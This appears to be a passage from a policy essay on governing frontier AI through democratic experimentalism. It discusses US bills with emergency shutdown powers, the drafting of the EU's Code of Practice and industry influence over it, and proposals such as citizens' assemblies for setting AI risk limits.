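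The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They would let states adopt stricter rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on the subjects it covers. Their announcement does not name the official who would use the emergency power, though the earlier House bill on shutdowns names a department, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

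None of these proposals amounts to drug-style approval, because a developer could normally release a model unless someone objected. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal came closer. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers of the most powerful systems would have to submit them for government testing before putting them on the market. Developers would have to take part in the programme to release a system, but they would not have to pass a test, so the bill worked much like a penalty default. Its stated purpose was also experimentalist, since the tests would give legislators "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later oversight (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, 2025). Officials would then have 360 days to recommend a permanent system,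 which could include licensing, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

Congress has moved slowly. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 23 November Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three current proposals for emergency shutdown powers in California and Congress, none of which had become law.

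### Fixed limits and revisable methods

A government could combine advance approval with experimentation by fixing a few prohibitions and approval requirements in a statute and letting officials and developers keep revising the methods. For example, the law might forbid publishing the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and require approval before a developer gives its most capable models access to the internet. Officials could change the approved tests and safeguards as they learned. A hiring tool would need no approval, since people can correct most of its errors.

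This would reserve advance approval for trials whose harm would be irreversible. It would also keep the theory's main advantage, because developers could still try different ways of containing a model and compare them.

Whoever controls the measurement can change what a legal limit allows without amending the law. American drug law has required proof of effectiveness since 1962, but in some fields the FDA now approves most or all new drugs based on substitute measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of whether patients live longer. Carpenter and Ezell note that researchers still argue about the merits of this. An AI regulator could likewise keep a ban on models that help novices make pathogens but raise the test score that counts as help. OpenAI's proposed capability limits would face the same problem. A change in such a score deserves the same scrutiny as a change in the limit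 itself.

Some lawyers would postpone the limits but prepare to impose them. Bullock (2026) and his co-author Christoph Winter call their strategy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well if AI becomes far more powerful. They would protect whistleblowers, require reports from developers, hire technical experts, encourage better security at laboratories and support independent evaluators. Bullock argues that such measures improve security with little harm to innovation. He points to the UK AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

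The strategy applies the reasoning behind quasi-option value, since it accepts a small loss now to gain information that will improve a later decision. Bullock expects objections from libertarians, who may fear that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and he admits he cannot rule this out. He also expects objections from people who already think the danger is serious and may find the strategy too weak, though he believes they should still prefer it to the present situation.

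Even with capacity in place, someone still has to make the hardest decision, which is when to use it. If officials see a danger but need a new statute to act, expert staff will shorten the review lag by only a few months. The strategy would work better if the law already gave officials a narrow emergency power, even if nobody used it for years. That power could also serve as a penalty default, since developers would know that officials could stop a model if its developer gave no satisfactory explanation.

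### Who may move the limits

Developers should not be able to relax a limit alone, since they profit from doing so, but giving the decision to an official creates other risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, only one federal official, a cabinet secretary, could stop a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary might punish a company that had offended the president, or spare one that had pleased him. The courts could correct an unjustified order fairly quickly. The bill offers much less protection if the Secretary does nothing, because a verifier could report the danger but not halt the model.

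One remedy would be to reverse the default, so that a verifier's finding would pause the model for two weeks unless the Secretary lifted the pause and published the reasons. The Secretary would keep the final decision but could no longer avoid it by staying silent. Verifiers would need protection from pressure by the developers that pay them, and would have to face a penalty for reckless findings.

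Loosening a limit by mistake is more likely to cause permanent harm than tightening one by mistake. This is a reason to let officials tighten limits quickly for a short period, as the 45-day orders would, but require more evidence and independent agreement before they loosen them. For the most dangerous activities, the legislature could keep the power to loosen limits for itself.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The official in charge of AI security could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. This is a flaw, because a model can advance the frontier with less computing power, as Anthropic's disclosure in December showed. If such a model proved dangerous, the Secretary could not use the emergency power against it until Congress changed the law.

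## Who takes part, and whether the process is democratic

An official who moves a safety limit changes the risks that millions of other people bear. Democratic experimentalists think those people should have a say in such decisions, but not mainly by voting.

### What "democratic" means in the theory

In a representative democracy, voters choose a legislature, which passes laws for officials to carry out. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge that experimentalist governance weakens the link between voters and rules, because the officials and experts who apply the rules also keep revising them. They judge whether the process is democratic by how the rules are revised. People affected by a rule should be able to challenge it, and decision-makers should have to explain their decisions in public. Existing participants should admit newcomers whose views they come to see as indispensable.

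One practical reason for this openness is that experts need information from the people affected. Sabel and Simon quote Dewey's remark that "only the man who wears the shoe knows where it pinches". A shoemaker knows more about leather than his customer does, but he has to ask where the shoe hurts. Experts need this information even more when nobody fully understands the problem.

Sabel and Zeitlin also think that giving reasons in public can unsettle rule by experts. An expert who advises a minister in private has to convince only the minister. In a peer review, the expert must defend her method to others who use a different one. If the exchange is public, campaigners learn that there is an alternative and can demand it. For example, after EU reviewers criticised Britain's first plan on poverty as too centralised, the government began regular talks with anti-poverty groups, which gained new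 access to civil servants.

The Danish and Belgian governments, by contrast, were reluctant to let such groups into employment policy, where unions and employers already had an established role. In 2003 national representatives weakened a Commission proposal to involve more people. The British example shows only that campaigners were included in the discussions, which is weaker evidence than a change in what poor people received would be. Sabel and Zeitlin do not claim that peer review is "intrinsically democratic". They say it loosens established authority in ways that may help people rebuild democracy later.

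### The case against experiments on poor people

In *Laboratories of destitution* (2008), the legal scholar David Super argues that the United States has already tried democratic experimentalism in antipoverty law, with bad results. Since the 1960s, he writes, that law has handed decisions to local and private bodies, encouraged participation, and replaced individual rights with case-by-case problem-solving. He believes this contributed to the suffering of poor people during and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and then kept the country from acting on the public concern that followed. Almost all the progress he finds came from central decisions made without wide participation.

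Super blames the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes that people agree on what the problem is and agree that government should act on it, and that they have reliable measures of success, plenty of time and little to lose by deliberating. In antipoverty law, left and right disagreed about what society owes poor people, and decades of local discussion did not resolve that disagreement.

He adds that experimentalists choose their own case studies, and that most of these are too new to show whether the results last. In *A New Constitutionalism for Liberals?*, Tushnet (2003) had made a related criticism of a study Sabel co-wrote on school reform in Texas and Kentucky. Tushnet found that the study described how each state came to try something new but did not show officials comparing results and copying the better methods.

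Experimentalists can answer that American antipoverty law left out much of their design, including agreed goals and a centre that makes states explain their results. Super grants that the law did not follow every step of the theory. This is a good reply to the charge that experimentalism produces little learning, but a weaker one to the charge of harm, because a government can easily devolve power without ever building the centre, and poor people then suffer. Bell, Taverna and colleagues (2018), in *Laboratories of Suffering*, conclude that scholars should first ask whether poor people have a meaningful part in democracy, since experimentalism depends on their participation.

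Sabel and Simon propose several protections for weaker participants. A neutral moderator can make sure everyone is heard, and the government can pay for weaker groups to do their own research. The government can also change what happens if the talks fail. Under the American Endangered Species Act, a developer whose project would damage a protected species' habitat may not build without an adequate conservation plan. Local approval counts heavily in judging the plan, so the developer needs its neighbours' cooperation. A family applying for welfare has no similar leverage over the welfare office. Sabel and Simon concede that even with these protections, people can rarely tell how far inequality has shaped the outcome.

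Frontier AI meets few of the assumptions on Super's list. People disagree about how serious the worst risks are, developers dispute the measures, and the delay in review leaves little time to deliberate.

### Elections and rights

Voters who dislike a law can vote against the legislators who passed it, but they can't vote out a committee of officials and company engineers. Experimentalists can reply that legislatures delegate technical decisions anyway, and that it is better to delegate them to an open process than a closed one. A legislature can also require that openness. The EU amended its law on environmental impact assessments in 1997 and 2003 to require authorities to notify affected people while every option was still open, and to respond to the concerns they raised. A resident could then demand a response, but would still need a court or an election to get a different decision.

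Critics also object that people cannot rely on a right if officials keep revising it. Until 1996, an American family that met the conditions for cash assistance had a legal right to it. The welfare reform of that year gave states fixed grants and wide discretion to try new approaches, but it also abolished that right, so families could no longer count on support while states experimented.

Sabel and Simon would rule out some results from the start, such as explicit racial discrimination, and let courts enforce basic requirements. Courts could raise those requirements as experience showed what institutions could achieve. Their example is the Prison Rape Elimination Act, which sets a general goal and requires prisons to write plans, measure their results and investigate the causes of assaults. Protection can thus improve without a new statute. But a duty to plan and investigate does little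 for a prisoner whom the plan has already failed to protect, so the theory needs fixed individual rights alongside revisable rules.

### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The drafting of the Code of Practice had several experimentalist features. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission appointed thirteen experts in September 2024 to write it. The experts led four working groups and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups, and authors and publishers worried about copyright. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts wrote that participants' feedback had led to "substantial changes".

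Developers had closer access to the drafters than anyone else. The European Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the Code was mainly addressed to them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by two campaign groups, reports that other participants could submit written questions before a meeting and vote on them, but could not unmute themselves or type comments. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

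The number of participants is a poor measure of their influence. If 1,000 people shared a two-hour meeting equally, each would speak for about seven seconds. The drafters had good reason to talk to developers at length, since developers know which tests are practical. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers.

The third draft became more favorable to developers on two disputed subjects. The second draft had required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. On copyright, the third draft replaced a duty to check datasets obtained from others with one to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about them.

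The identical wording is strong evidence that the companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. There was also a legal argument for the change, since the AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and a weak model can discriminate too. If the drafters had had to answer the main objections in public, as authorities must in environmental assessments, outsiders could better judge whether this argument or the companies' pressure persuaded the drafters.

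Some of the process was hidden altogether. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. This late access is harder to defend than the early workshops, because other participants had little chance left to respond. Corporate Europe Observatory also found that the consultants who helped run the process had ties to developers. One consultancy, Wavestone, had worked with Microsoft to promote its AI assistant to French companies. The consultants mainly organised meetings, but sources said they also reviewed or summarised written comments. The two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman.

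Reactions to the final text were mixed. It left discrimination out of the four risks that developers must always assess, but required them to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed this wider coverage and said the Code reflected most of its recommendations. Large technology companies founded this non-profit, so its approval is weak evidence that outsiders were heard. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency. In Jahangir (2025), *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi judged that civil society groups were "mildly happy", copyright holders less so, and developers the least happy.

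Developers could win many concessions and still dislike the result, so their unhappiness does not show that they had little influence. Their main advantage was that the Code was voluntary and would have achieved little if they had refused to sign, as Meta did. One civil society representative said the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". Reporters Without Borders walked out, but the Code did not depend on its signature. In the theory's terms, the developers faced only a weak penalty default, and the other participants had no means of imposing one.

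### Proposals to bring in the public

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that because AI will affect everyone, everyone should have a part in governing it. Under co-governance, members of the public hold some decision-making power, help set the agenda and stay involved for months or years. Most participants in drafting the Code were involved for that long, but they had no decision-making power and did not help set the agenda.

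The chapter's main example is Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million people that let residents decide how to spend more than 10% of its budget. Each year, over 14,000 residents set priorities in neighbourhood meetings and larger assemblies. The city's legislature approved their choices, and residents then checked whether the city had carried them out. A study the chapter cites found less corruption and less capture of officials by private interests.

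Porto Alegre's residents could see whether the city had paved a road, but few people can tell whether a safeguard in an AI model works, so the public would find it harder to check what a developer had done. The residents also depended on the goodwill of elected officials, and a later mayor suspended the programme in 2017. The chapter suggests citizens' assemblies, local liaison officers and public comment for AI, but does not design a system.

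A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore wants assemblies around the world to feed into a global one. This would include people whom American and European laws leave out but a disaster could still harm.

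Landemore fears there may not be time to begin with assemblies. She would start with a consultation that AI companies run through their chatbots, which already reach more than a billion people. Within months, the consultation could produce a draft statement of what people want AI to do and what they want it never to do. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, and the assemblies could later amend or replace it.

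Small trials suggest this is feasible. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. Landemore reports that in some areas the model was less biased than one trained on the company's own principles. But nothing obliged Anthropic to use the public's principles, and in January 2026 it published a new "constitution" for its Claude models that a small internal team had written, with input from outside experts and the model itself.

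Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the models might distort their views. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* of 25 leading models, whose answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries used for comparison. The AI companies would also control the tools that summarised people's opinions of those companies. Using several companies' models would help a little, and discussion among people would help more. The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments face consequences for ignoring.

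### What ordinary people can decide

An assembly's recommendations can gain legal force if a legislature or the voters act on them. In 2017, an Irish citizens' assembly recommended that the country allow abortion, and about two-thirds of voters approved the necessary constitutional change the following year. The referendum took place about 18 months after the assembly first discussed the subject. A similar assembly would be too slow to update a test score, but it could help set a limit that is meant to last.

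Ordinary people are well placed to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose releasing a model now, instead of in a year, would speed up medical research but add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a deadly epidemic. Biologists and engineers can try to estimate both effects, but their expertise does not settle whether the faster research is worth the added risk. If the experts cannot estimate the danger at all, an assembly of citizens can still decide whether the developer must prove the model safe or the government must prove it dangerous.

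An assembly can also consider who bears the risk. The developer's shareholders would profit from an early release, while people who never used the model could die in the epidemic. Members might accept the release only if the developer carried insurance for the victims, or they might reject it because money cannot compensate people who die.

Secrecy limits what the public can examine. A lay panel should not read instructions for getting around a biological safeguard, since every additional reader makes a leak more likely. But it could ask evaluators who had seen them how often the safeguard failed and what the tests might have missed. Lay people can handle some confidential evidence, as American grand juries do. The panel's members would still have to trust the evaluators on technical points, as most legislators do.

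In an emergency, such as a model attacking hospitals, an official has to stop the model within hours and has no time to assemble participants. A standing panel could review the decision before a 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act expired, and require the official to explain publicly why the order should continue or end.
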